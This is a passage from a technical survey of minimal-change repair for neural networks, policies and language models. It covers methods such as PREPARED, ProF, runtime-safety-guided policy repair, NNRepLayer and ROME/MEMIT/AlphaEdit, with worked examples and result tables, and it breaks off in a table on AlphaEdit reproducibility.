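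Listing the corners becomes impossible when there are many inputs. If a network must give the same label to every image close to a given one, the requirement covers a box with one dimension per pixel value. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

### Output bounds as functions of the weights

PREPARED, which Tao and Thakur introduced in 2024, derives bounds on the network's outputs that hold for the whole input set and depend on the unknown weights. A linear program then finds the smallest weight change that keeps these bounds within the required limits. The method does not need the corners or the linear regions.

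Suppose an unknown weight w multiplies an input that lies between l and u. The product can never exceed the larger of lw and uw. PREPARED represents this upper bound with a new unknown, t, and two constraints:

t ≥ lw
t ≥ uw

Both are linear, because l and u are known numbers. Adding the bounds for all of a neuron's inputs and its bias gives an upper bound on its weighted sum. The ReLU function needs two more constraints, which make the neuron's upper bound at least zero and at least as large as the bound on the sum. Lower bounds work similarly, except that the method approximates the ReLU function by multiplying the lower bound on the sum by a fixed number between 0 and 1.

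In the next layer, the bounds on the inputs are unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the constraints nonlinear. PREPARED therefore changes only the biases in later layers.

The bounds are valid but can be loose. In Fu and Li's example, each neuron can reach a value of 2 somewhere in the input square, so the bound on the output is 4. The true maximum is 3, because no input brings both neurons to 2 at once. Changing the first neuron's weight on x₂ from 2 to 1 would be a correct repair with a total change of 1, but the program would reject it because the bound would still be 3. If only the hidden layer can change, the program needs a total change of 2 to bring the bound down to 2, twice as much as necessary. A repair may also exist when the program is infeasible, since the true outputs may be within the limits even when the bounds are not.

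In return, the method is fast. Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 pairs of a network and a property it violated, taken from the 2022 verification competition. It repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds. Two combinations of an older repair method with a verifier repaired 185 and 117 within ten minutes each. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results do not show how much the repairs affected other inputs.

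Tests on two image classifiers did measure accuracy. One classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, has 17.2 million parameters; the other, trained on TinyImageNet, has 51.9 million. Each repair had to guarantee the correct label for 50 foggy images and for every image within a tiny distance of any of them. The table compares PREPARED with Tao's method and with two training methods, DL2 and SABR, each combined with a verifier.

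| Method | CIFAR-10: images repaired | Accuracy | Time | TinyImageNet: images repaired | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 | 79.24% | – | 0 | 28.85% | – |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s | 50 | 28.16% | 663 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.83% | 4 h (timeout) |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s | 50 | 20.24% | 230 s |
| Tao's method | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s | 12 | 28.75% | 417 s |

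PREPARED kept the most accuracy among the methods that repaired all 50 images, but it reduced the network's provable robustness on other images. Before the repair, a verifier could prove for 75.77% of test images that the CIFAR-10 network gave the right label to the image and to everything within the same tiny distance of it. After the repair, this fell to 71.45%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is a net loss of about 430 proofs, compared with 50 gained through the repair.

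Tao and Thakur also repaired a 12-layer language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. A verifier had proved that it was robust to small changes in its numerical inputs for 60 of 66 sentences. After the repair, it was provably robust for all 66, and accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. In another test, they edited a network that simulates flow in the Earth's mantle so that it would conserve mass. The mass-conservation error fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², matching the reference data, while the network's overall prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

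### Provable fairness repair

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, from May 2026, uses similar bounds to remove discrimination between individuals. Its specification requires a network to give the same yes-or-no decision to people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The requirement can also extend to people who differ slightly in other attributes, for example by a few years of age.

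The method, ProF, first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer. This stage also includes the ordinary training loss on a small sample of data, to preserve accuracy. ProF then finds the smallest total change to the output layer that meets the requirement. For each person in the repair set, the output must be either non-negative for everyone similar to that person or negative for all of them. A yes-or-no variable represents this choice, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program.

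How much the output layer has to change depends on how tightly the method bounds the hidden values. In one of the paper's examples, a protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and another attribute x₂ from −1 to 1. The network computes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)
output = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The network outputs 0.2, a "yes", for a person at (4, 0), but −0.6, a "no", for a similar person at (8, 1). Each of the two hidden values can reach 14, but their sum can't exceed 16, so a total change of 0.075 to the two output weights would be enough to repair the network. A program that bounds the hidden values separately has to allow for a sum of 28, and it makes a total change of 0.129. ProF uses linear bounds that relate the hidden values to the inputs, which limits the sum to 19.6 and the total change to about 0.098.

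These tighter bounds would normally create products of weight changes and hidden values. ProF avoids these products by replacing the search for the worst hidden values with its Lagrange dual, which has the same optimal value.

Any solution guarantees consistent decisions for each person in the repair set and everyone similar to them. ProF also reduced unfairness by 95.93% on average across full datasets and by 93.16% across the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. These reductions were measured and are not guaranteed.

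The proof also doesn't limit the loss of accuracy. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition, however often the answer is wrong. Only the first stage takes accuracy into account, and its changes to the earlier layers don't count towards the cost that the second stage minimises, so the final network may not be the closest fair network to the original.

### Networks with over a billion parameters

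By 2025, linear programs could repair much larger networks if the specification covered only a finite list of inputs. That year, Tao and Thakur introduced ProGrad, which constrains a network's gradients. These measure how strongly the network's output responds to each part of the input, so engineers can use the constraints to make a classifier rely on the right part of an image. ProGrad holds the on/off pattern constant in the same way as Tao's method. It can also leave most layers unchanged, so the size of the linear program depends only on the edited layers.

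Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier whose output depended on the wrong areas of noisy photographs. For each photograph, they required the map of influential areas to closely match the map for the clean version. ProGrad met every constraint for 1,000 photographs in just under four hours, and accuracy fell from 78.31% to 77.43%. The best fine-tuning method met about 34% of the constraints.

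They also edited two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, so that each word's influence on a sentiment judgement matched its influence in a larger model. ProGrad met all the constraints for 200 sentences in 10 minutes for Llama and 32 minutes for Qwen. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.55% to 59.63%, while Qwen's rose from 85.89% to 88.07%.

Qwen3-1.7B has about 33 times as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network that PREPARED repaired, but ProGrad's guarantee for it is much narrower. PREPARED proved that the network gives the correct label throughout a small region around each image. ProGrad's constraints hold only for the exact sentences in the list, so the proof does not cover a sentence with even one word changed.

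## Repairing learned policies

A classifier's specification can treat each input separately, but a policy's actions help determine its next inputs. Changing the action in one state therefore changes how often the policy visits other states. Suppose a policy fails half the time in a state that 1% of its runs reach, so 0.5% of runs fail there. If a repair elsewhere sends every run through that state, 50% of runs will fail there, even though the policy still acts there as it did before.

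Specifications for policies usually describe whole runs, and the repair cost can also be defined over them. Repair changes only the policy and leaves the transition probabilities of the MDP fixed, which avoids the objection that editing a model does not change the world it describes.

### The least change to a table of choices

The simplest kind of policy is a table that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues look for the smallest change to such a table that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. They call the result a counterfactual strategy because it describes what the agent could have done differently.

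Their example is a client who applies for a loan. The client makes a mistake on the form 5% of the time and then always gives up sooner or later. The bank grants half of the correct applications and returns the rest for reworking. At that stage the client quits with probability 0.7, and an application that the client resubmits fails with probability 0.2. The probability of ending without a loan is:

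0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411

The specification allows the client to end without a loan with probability at most 0.2. The counterfactual strategy changes one decision, lowering the probability of quitting during reworking from 0.7 to 0.14. The client then ends without a loan with probability 0.198.

In the general program, σ(s, a) is the original probability of action a in state s, p(s, a) is the new one, and x(s) is the probability of reaching the bad state from s:

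minimise r₀D₀ + r₁D₁ + r∞D∞
subject to x(s) = Σₐ Σₛ′ p(s, a) P(s, a, s′) x(s′)
and x(bad) = 1, x(start) ≤ γ
and Σₐ p(s, a) = 1, with every p(s, a) ≥ 0

Here P(s, a, s′) is the fixed probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and x is zero in states from which the bad state is unreachable. The cost combines three distances, with weights r₀, r₁ and r∞. All three use the amount of probability that the repair moves in each state:

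Δ(s) = ½ Σₐ abs(σ(s, a) − p(s, a))

D₀ is the number of states where Δ(s) is positive, D₁ is the average of Δ(s), and D∞ is the largest Δ(s). In the loan example, the client has a choice in four states. Δ(s) is 0.56 in one of them and zero in the others, so D₀ is 1, D₁ is 0.14 and D∞ is 0.56. Changing other decisions as well, such as what to do after a mistake, could reduce D∞ to about 0.51 but would increase D₀.

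The specification has to hold only for the repaired policy, so the program needs one equation per state instead of one inequality per action. But the products of p(s, a) and x(s′) again make the problem non-convex.

Kobialka and colleagues tested the program on models learned from four datasets. GrepS records customers of a service that tests programming skills, BPIC12 and BPIC17 record loan applications at a bank, and MSSD records listening sessions on Spotify. The tests used random initial policies and limits γ from 0.0001 to 1.

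| Data | Problems | Solved optimally | Proved infeasible | Solved, perhaps not optimally | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrepS | 110 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| BPIC12 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BPIC17 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| MSSD, 10% of sessions | 1,100 | 710 | 388 | 0 | 2 |
| MSSD, 30% of sessions | 1,100 | 703 | 320 | 17 | 60 |
| MSSD, all sessions | 1,100 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

No problem in the first three datasets took longer than about five seconds to solve. In one BPIC12 problem, the repair lowered the probability of a negative outcome from 0.64 to 0.09, and the program listed the changes as advice for the client. The MSSD results are weaker than they look in the table. For each MSSD model, 700 of the optimal solutions were for limits of 0.4 or more, cases that Kobialka and colleagues call trivial. The solver therefore found ten non-trivial repairs with 10% of the sessions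 and none with all the sessions.

The three distances also do not account for how often a run reaches each state. A change to what the client does after a mistake, which happens in 5% of runs, counts as much as an equal change during reworking, which happens in 47.5%.

### The fewest changes to one run

Another way to measure the size of a change is to count the changed actions along a run. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) takes a recorded run with a poor total reward and looks for the fewest changes to its actions that would have guaranteed an expected reward above a threshold.

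Two things make the answer uncertain. Engineers usually estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, and many causal models can share the same transition probabilities but disagree about what would have happened after a different action. Lally and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on each counterfactual probability that cover both kinds of uncertainty, under two standard assumptions about how counterfactual outcomes behave. They then choose actions against the worst probabilities within these bounds:

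V(s, t, k) = maxₐ min E[R(s, a) + V(s′, t + 1, k′)]

V is the best reward the policy can guarantee from state s at time t with k changes left. The minimum is over the possible transition probabilities. If a is the recorded action, k′ equals k; otherwise it equals k − 1. Once k reaches zero, the policy must repeat the recorded actions. The answer is the smallest k for which V at the start reaches the threshold.

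In one test, an agent on a grid had walked into a fire. With one change, it would have turned back early and avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but would not have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal on more than 60% of those paths. The number of changes needed therefore depends on whether the requirement is to avoid the fire or to reach the goal.

Lally and colleagues also compared their method with a popular approach that assumes one causal model, Gumbel-max. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, policies from their method had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, close to the 34.7 achievable with exact transition probabilities. Policies based on Gumbel-max averaged −4.8. That model often underestimated how many actions had to change.

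The guarantee holds at the confidence level of the estimated probabilities, which was 90% in these tests. It covers only a hypothetical repeat of one run, so engineers who want a policy for future runs still have to repair the policy itself.

### The KL projection

KL divergence measures the cost over all the runs a policy might produce. Let P(U) be the probability that the original policy produces run U, and Q(U) the probability that the repaired one does. The divergence is:

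KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(U) ln(Q(U) / P(U))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and is measured in nats. If only the policy changes, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving the divergence between the old and new action probabilities, summed over the states that the repaired policy visits. In the loan example, a divergence during reworking therefore counts 9.5 times as much as an equal one after a mistake.

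Let V(U) be 1 if run U violates the requirement and 0 if it does not. The repair problem is:

minimise KL(Q, P)
subject to Σ Q(U)V(U) ≤ b
and Σ Q(U) = 1

Give the two constraints the multipliers λ and ν. At the minimum, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each Q(U) is zero:

ln(Q(U) / P(U)) + 1 + λV(U) + ν = 0

Solving for Q gives:

Q(U) = P(U) exp(−λV(U)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL divergence is convex in Q and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the global optimum. KL-constrained tuning of language models is based on the same formula.

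Suppose a policy violates the requirement in 20% of runs and the limit is 5%. The constraint holds with equality:

0.2e^(−λ) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−λ)) = 0.05

This gives e^(−λ) ≈ 0.21 and λ ≈ 1.56. The cost is:

0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.2) + 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.8) ≈ 0.094 nats

The projection makes every violating run a quarter as likely and every other run about 1.19 times as likely, so the acceptable runs keep their relative frequencies. The multiplier λ is again a shadow price, so lowering the limit from 5% to 4% should add about 0.016 nats to the divergence. The exact increase is 0.017. Removing all violations would require a divergence of 0.223 nats and an infinite λ.

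A policy may be unable to produce the distribution Q. Suppose a driver takes a bend fast in half of all runs and a fast car skids with probability 0.4, so 20% of runs end in a skid, and the limit is 5%. In the projected distribution, the car goes fast in about 41% of runs, but only 12% of those end in a skid. The driver cannot achieve this, because fast cars still skid 40% of the time, so going fast in 41% of runs would cause skids in 16% of all runs. To meet the limit, the driver must go fast in at most 12.5% of runs, at a cost of 0.316 nats. The cost of the projection is therefore a lower bound on the cost of repair when chance events outside the policy's control affect the outcome.

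The projection also cannot introduce new behaviour. If the original policy never produces a certain run, any Q that gives it positive probability has infinite cost, so a deterministic policy needs some added randomness before KL divergence can serve as a repair cost.

### Reward repair and the overtaking car

Ghosh and colleagues use the projection to repair a reward function. They learn the rewards from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the probability of a run is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. Multiplying this probability by exp(−λV(U)) has the same effect as subtracting λ from the total reward of every violating run. They then fit a new reward function to Q, using the original features. If those features cannot distinguish violating runs from others, the new rewards can only approximate Q.

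In this formulation, λ is an importance weight that the user sets in advance, not a multiplier that the solver computes from a limit. With a slack variable in the constraint, the weight determines the remaining violation rate. With the slack penalty set to 1, a weight of 1 would reduce a 20% violation rate to 8.4%, and a weight of 3 would reduce it to 1.2%.

The paper's example is a car that has to overtake a van. States S0 to S4 are successive positions in the right lane and S5 to S9 are positions in the left lane. The van is at S2, the car's target is S4, and S10 means that the car has left the road or failed to return in time. In each state the car can go forward, move left or move right. From one demonstration, Ghosh and colleagues learned this reward:

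0.38 × lane + 0.29 × distance from the nearest unsafe state + 1.21 × target

The best policy for this reward drives straight on from S1 and hits the van. The repair solved the following problem, where θ is the list of three weights:

minimise abs(θ′ − θ)
subject to value(S1, left) > value(S1, forward)

The value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then following the policy. The solution raised the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 and left the other two weights unchanged. The new best policy moves left in S1.

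This program contains no KL divergence and no probabilities of runs, so the example does not test the projection. Distance between reward weights is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, because multiplying all three weights by ten would leave the best policy the same.

The repair also has a side effect. Both the old and the new policy move left in S0, so a car that starts there never reaches S1 if its actions work as intended. The only difference for that car is that it now returns to the right lane from S8 instead of S9. The constraint compares two actions in a single state and does not cover the rest of the run.

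### Learning from a safety controller

Neural policies for robots and cars usually cover too many states to list in a table. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) repair such a policy using a safety controller, a shield that checks against a model of the system whether each action leaves a safe way to continue.

The simplest repair trains the policy on the runs that the two controllers produce together, and repeats this until the safety controller no longer intervenes. Zhou and colleagues call this naive repair, because the policy copies the safety controller's actions even when they are inefficient. They bound the extra cost of the interventions over H steps by:

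ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Here ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of interventions in at least one, two and three states. The bound grows with the square of H, although the true cost is at most H because each step costs at most 1. In a task with H = 100, a 2% chance of three interventions adds 99 to the bound, when the whole task can cost at most 100. The bound shows why repeated interventions might be harmful, but it is a poor estimate of the actual loss.

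Minimally deviating repair keeps the new policy close to the original. Its cost comes from KL divergence, with Gaussian noise added to the original policy's actions so that no run has zero probability. Minimising the divergence then amounts to minimising the squared differences between the two policies' actions along the new policy's runs. The method works as follows:

1. Use naive repair to obtain a safe policy and a set of safe runs.
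2. Adjust the states and actions in these runs to bring the actions closer to the original policy's, while keeping every state safe according to the model.
3. Train the policy on the adjusted runs.
4. Apply naive repair again if the safety controller still intervenes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the difference from the original policy stops shrinking.

In the first test, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill at a speed of at most 0.02. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. Naive repair increased the average to 89.3 steps, while minimally deviating repair increased it to only 84.9.

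The second test used a driving simulator. A car controlled by a policy trained to drive at 8 metres per second hit a frictionless patch on a roundabout and skidded out of its lane. The requirement was that the car return to its lane within five seconds.

| Policy on the slippery road | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 420 |
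| Original with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 413 |

Of the four policies, only the original never returned to its lane. Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the minimally deviating one stayed in its lane.

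Repair also saves computation. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to find an action, but the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The neural network took 0.0003 seconds.

Neither method proves that the repaired policy is safe, because both rely on sampled runs in which the safety controller did not intervene. Each round of the hill test used 20 runs. Even if the controller intervened in none of them, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

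### Quadratic programs with integer variables

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) replaces sampling with an exact solver. Its method, NNRepLayer, changes one layer of a ReLU network. It minimises the squared error on recorded examples plus the largest weight change, while keeping the network's outputs for those examples within hard limits.

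The repair can switch neurons on or off, so the program needs a way to express max(0, z). If z always lies between −3 and 5, the solver can use a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
y ≤ z + 3(1 − d)
y ≤ 5d

These constraints force y to equal z when d = 1. When d = 0, they force y to be zero and allow only values of z that are zero or negative. Every constraint is linear and the cost is quadratic, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Unlike the linear programs that hold the on/off pattern fixed, it also searches over patterns. It needs an integer variable for each affected neuron on each example, so repairing a hidden layer of 32 neurons just before the output layer, with 150 examples, takes 4,800 integer variables.

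Majd and colleagues used the method on a powered ankle prosthesis. A network with three hidden layers learned from a healthy person's walk to predict the ankle angle using sensors on the leg. The repairs limited the angle, limited how fast it changed, or kept it out of a certain range when the thigh was at certain angles. Integer variables can express this last constraint, which allows angles either below or above the forbidden range.

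The table shows the share of faulty test inputs that each method corrected and the share of previously safe test inputs that it made faulty, both averaged over 50 repairs. REASSURE is the patching method from the previous section.

| Method | Angle limit | Rate limit | Conditional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | Infeasible |
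| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| Retraining | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |

For the first two limits, retraining did almost as well as NNRepLayer, which had a clear advantage only for the conditional limit. NNRepLayer took between two and eight minutes on average, while fine-tuning took less than half a minute. With layers of up to 256 neurons, some repairs took ten hours. Changing only the output layer was infeasible for both the rate limit and the conditional limit.

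A healthy volunteer then walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, and the controller stayed within its angle and rate limits. But the proof covers only the examples in the program. To extend it to a whole set of inputs, engineers would have to run the method in a loop with a verifier that finds counterexamples.

These limits also apply to one output at a time and do not cover what the action does to the wearer, such as the pressure on the heel a moment later. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network that predicts the consequences of an action. The repair minimises the squared difference from the original policy's actions, subject to limits on the predicted consequences. Like SpecRepair, it retrains the policy network with penalties that rise until all the training examples comply. It can therefore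 change every layer, but it no longer uses the exact solver.

For the prosthesis, the second network predicted heel pressure 30 steps ahead, and the limit was 50 newtons per square centimetre. The repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe test examples, and the pressure stayed within the limit when a volunteer walked on the device. The repair also increased the error in the predicted ankle angles on inputs that had been safe before, by 2% when the policy received pressure-sensor readings and by 30% when it did not. Majd and colleagues tested only one person, so the results may not carry over to other wearers.

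### Repairing the agent and a safety critic together

A counterexample for a policy is an initial state from which the run becomes unsafe. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* explains why counterexamples are harder to remove from a policy than from a classifier. Every check requires simulating the whole run. The gradient also passes through the policy once per step, so it can become very large. If each step multiplied it by 1.1, for example, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

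The proposed solution is a safety critic, a network that predicts how safe a run from a given state will be. The true value is the lowest safety score of any state in the run, which is negative if the run ever becomes unsafe. With the critic's prediction in place of a simulation, the problem becomes:

maximise the expected total reward
subject to critic(s₀) ≥ 0 for every known counterexample s₀

Requiring the critic's scores to be non-negative gives a constraint that gradient methods can handle, but the critic may be wrong. If it rates a counterexample (an initial state from which the policy fails) as safe, the constraint does not force the policy to change there. The method therefore repairs both networks in turn. It trains the critic to give a negative score to every counterexample for the current policy, then changes the policy until the critic's scores are non-negative. The process repeats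 if simulations find any remaining counterexamples.

The two repairs can alternate indefinitely. After the policy changes, the critic may stop classifying the original policy as unsafe, and the policy can then return to its original parameters. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this particular loop. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often the method succeeds or how much reward the repaired policies lose.

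### Preserving verified behaviour

A repair that changes a policy only slightly on average can still break a particular behaviour. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital robot that reaches its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. Correcting the kitchen route might make the robot drive unsafely in the bedroom.

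They therefore make preservation a hard constraint. The repaired policy must still provably succeed from every initial state where a verifier had already proved success, and the goal is to add as many further initial states as possible. Their method, ISAR, divides the initial states into regions and works as follows:

1. Use a verifier to find the regions from which every run provably succeeds.
2. Choose a failing region and make random changes to the network's weights.
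3. Score each change by how far the runs from that region are from meeting the requirement, with a barrier that protects the regions that already succeed.
4. Accept improvements, and sometimes accept a slightly worse network to escape a local optimum.
5. After working through the failing regions, verify the final network.

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on an underwater vehicle and on the hill-climbing car. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car, without losing any verified region. The other methods compared, including minimally deviating repair and integer programming, did not preserve all verified regions. The low figure for the car shows that a policy can be hard to correct when so much of its behaviour has to remain provably safe. ISAR does not minimise the distance from the original policy, so behaviour outside the specification may change.

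### Constrained reinforcement learning

Engineers can also include safety requirements when they train a policy. Constrained reinforcement learning typically solves this problem:

maximise the expected total reward
subject to expected total safety cost ≤ d

During training, the policy collects experience, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward while keeping the average safety cost within the limit. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) does this gradually. At each step, the method computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to be closer to meeting the constraints, then trains a neural network to copy it. The paper proves that such steps converge to the set of safe policies. The simplest version of the method matched or outperformed carefully tuned alternatives.

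Constrained reinforcement learning does not keep the result near an existing policy. If driving slowly earned more reward in the earlier example, constrained reinforcement learning would produce a driver that never goes fast. Least-cost repair would reduce fast driving only to 12.5% of runs, because that is enough to meet the limit.

Majd and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot that moves between hospital rooms. All the methods started from the same policy, which was learned from half an hour of demonstrations. Constrained policy optimisation is a standard form of constrained reinforcement learning, and the safety-layer method filters the robot's actions during training. The table gives their results when the robot was rewarded only for reaching the goal.

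| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Safe moments | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 68.7% | 74.4% | 0.5 h |
| Repair with a predictive model | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3.5 h |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 74.4% | 99.3% | 3.5 h |
| Constrained policy optimisation, longer training | 96.8% | 99.7% | 25.5 h |
| Safety layer | 78.2% | 99.8% | 6.5 h |
| Safety layer, longer training | 94.1% | 99.9% | 24.5 h |

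The repaired policy reached the goal more often, and repair needed much less time with the robot, which matters when a person is wearing it. But the robot came too close to an obstacle in 2.2% of moments after the repair, compared with 0.3% or less after longer reinforcement learning. The repair also depended on the accuracy of the network that predicted collisions. When that accuracy was below 96%, fewer than 90% of runs reached the goal.

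## Repairing language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using scores it gives to every token in its vocabulary. The exact methods of the earlier sections need a verifier and a precise specification, and a model that writes free text has neither. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and no existing verifier can prove how the model would respond to all of them. A requirement such as "does not give harmful advice" also has no precise formula, because whether advice is harmful depends on its meaning and on who receives it.

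Engineers therefore replace the trust constraint with something they can compute. For a wrong fact or an offensive phrase, they list examples with the outputs they want and look for a small edit to the weights that produces those outputs. For broad requirements such as harmlessness, they train a second model to score responses and limit the average score over a sample.

### The smallest edit to a matrix

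Each layer of a language model contains matrices of weights. A matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Suppose that the output for one input k should be v instead. The least-cost repair is the change Δ that solves:

minimise ‖Δ‖²
subject to (W + Δ)k = v

Here ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Let r = v − Wk, the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The constraint then becomes Δk = r, which is a separate equation for each row of Δ. The product of row i with k must equal rᵢ. Any part of the row perpendicular to k would add to the cost without affecting this product, so the cheapest row is a multiple of k, namely rᵢk / |k|². Stacking the rows gives the whole edit:

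Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

The symbol kᵀ means k written as a row. The size of the edit, ‖Δ‖, is |r| / |k|.

Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and the input (1, 1) should produce (1, 2). Only the second row of Δ needs to be nonzero. If its entries are a and b, the constraint is a + b = 1, and a² + b² is smallest when a = b = 0.5. This edit also changes the outputs for other inputs. The input (1, 0) used to produce (1, 0) and now produces (1, 0.5).

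If (1, 0) must keep its output, a has to be zero, so b must be 1.

| Input | Original output | Smallest edit | Smallest edit that protects (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Size of edit | – | 0.71 | 1 |

Protecting (1, 0) makes the edit larger and moves the disturbance to (0, 1), which nothing protects.

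The same approach works for any list of protected inputs. Let u be k minus its projection onto the span of the protected inputs. The smallest edit is r uᵀ / |u|², and its size is |r| / |u|. If k is (1, 0.1) and (1, 0) is protected, u is (0, 0.1), so the edit is about ten times as large as it would be without protection. If u is zero, the repair is infeasible.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Editing methods apply this mathematics to facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the latest Olympic Games", "were held in" and "Paris". In certain layers, k encodes the subject and relation, and Wk encodes the object. To change the fact, an editor finds a vector v that makes the model produce the new object, then changes W so that it maps k to v.

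ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits one fact in one layer. It changes the output for k exactly, as in the formula above, but its cost is how much the edit moves the outputs for a large collection of typical inputs. If (1, 0) occurs four times as often as (0, 1) in the example, the cost becomes 4a² + b². This is lowest when a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so the output for the more common input moves by only 0.2.

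MEMIT, from 2023, edits many facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ and V₁ be the inputs and wanted outputs for the new facts, and let the columns of K₀ be the inputs for facts to preserve. MEMIT minimises the sum of two errors:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT doesn't require either error to be zero, so its solution can allow some of both. If the inputs to preserve are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the solution is a = b = 1/3. The input (1, 1) then produces (1, 1.67) instead of (1, 2), and the output for each preserved input changes by 0.33.

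AlphaEdit makes preservation a hard constraint by allowing only edits in the null space of K₀, meaning edits for which ΔK₀ = 0, as in the last column of the table. Among these, it minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty on the size of the edit, so the edit may not fully store the new facts. In the example, protecting (1, 0) and using a penalty of b² would give b = 0.5, half the wanted change.

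The protection is approximate. Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 facts taken at random from Wikipedia. Because these facts far outnumber the dimensions of the input vectors, hardly any edit would leave all of them exactly unchanged. AlphaEdit therefore also permits edits in directions where the facts' input vectors have only small components, namely the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. It protects facts that the user edited earlier less strongly, only adding a penalty for disturbing them.

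Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. The first two columns below give the share of tests in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the score on prompts about closely related subjects, whose answers should stay the same.

| Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Related subjects |
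|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did best on all three measures, but its score for related subjects, which were not necessarily among the protected facts, still fell by more than 20 percentage points. Its advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT already reached 98.6% on the original wording with the older GPT-J.

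### Damage after thousands of edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated these tests with the original code and obtained nearly the same scores. They then extended the tests to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often the models preferred the new answer.

| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
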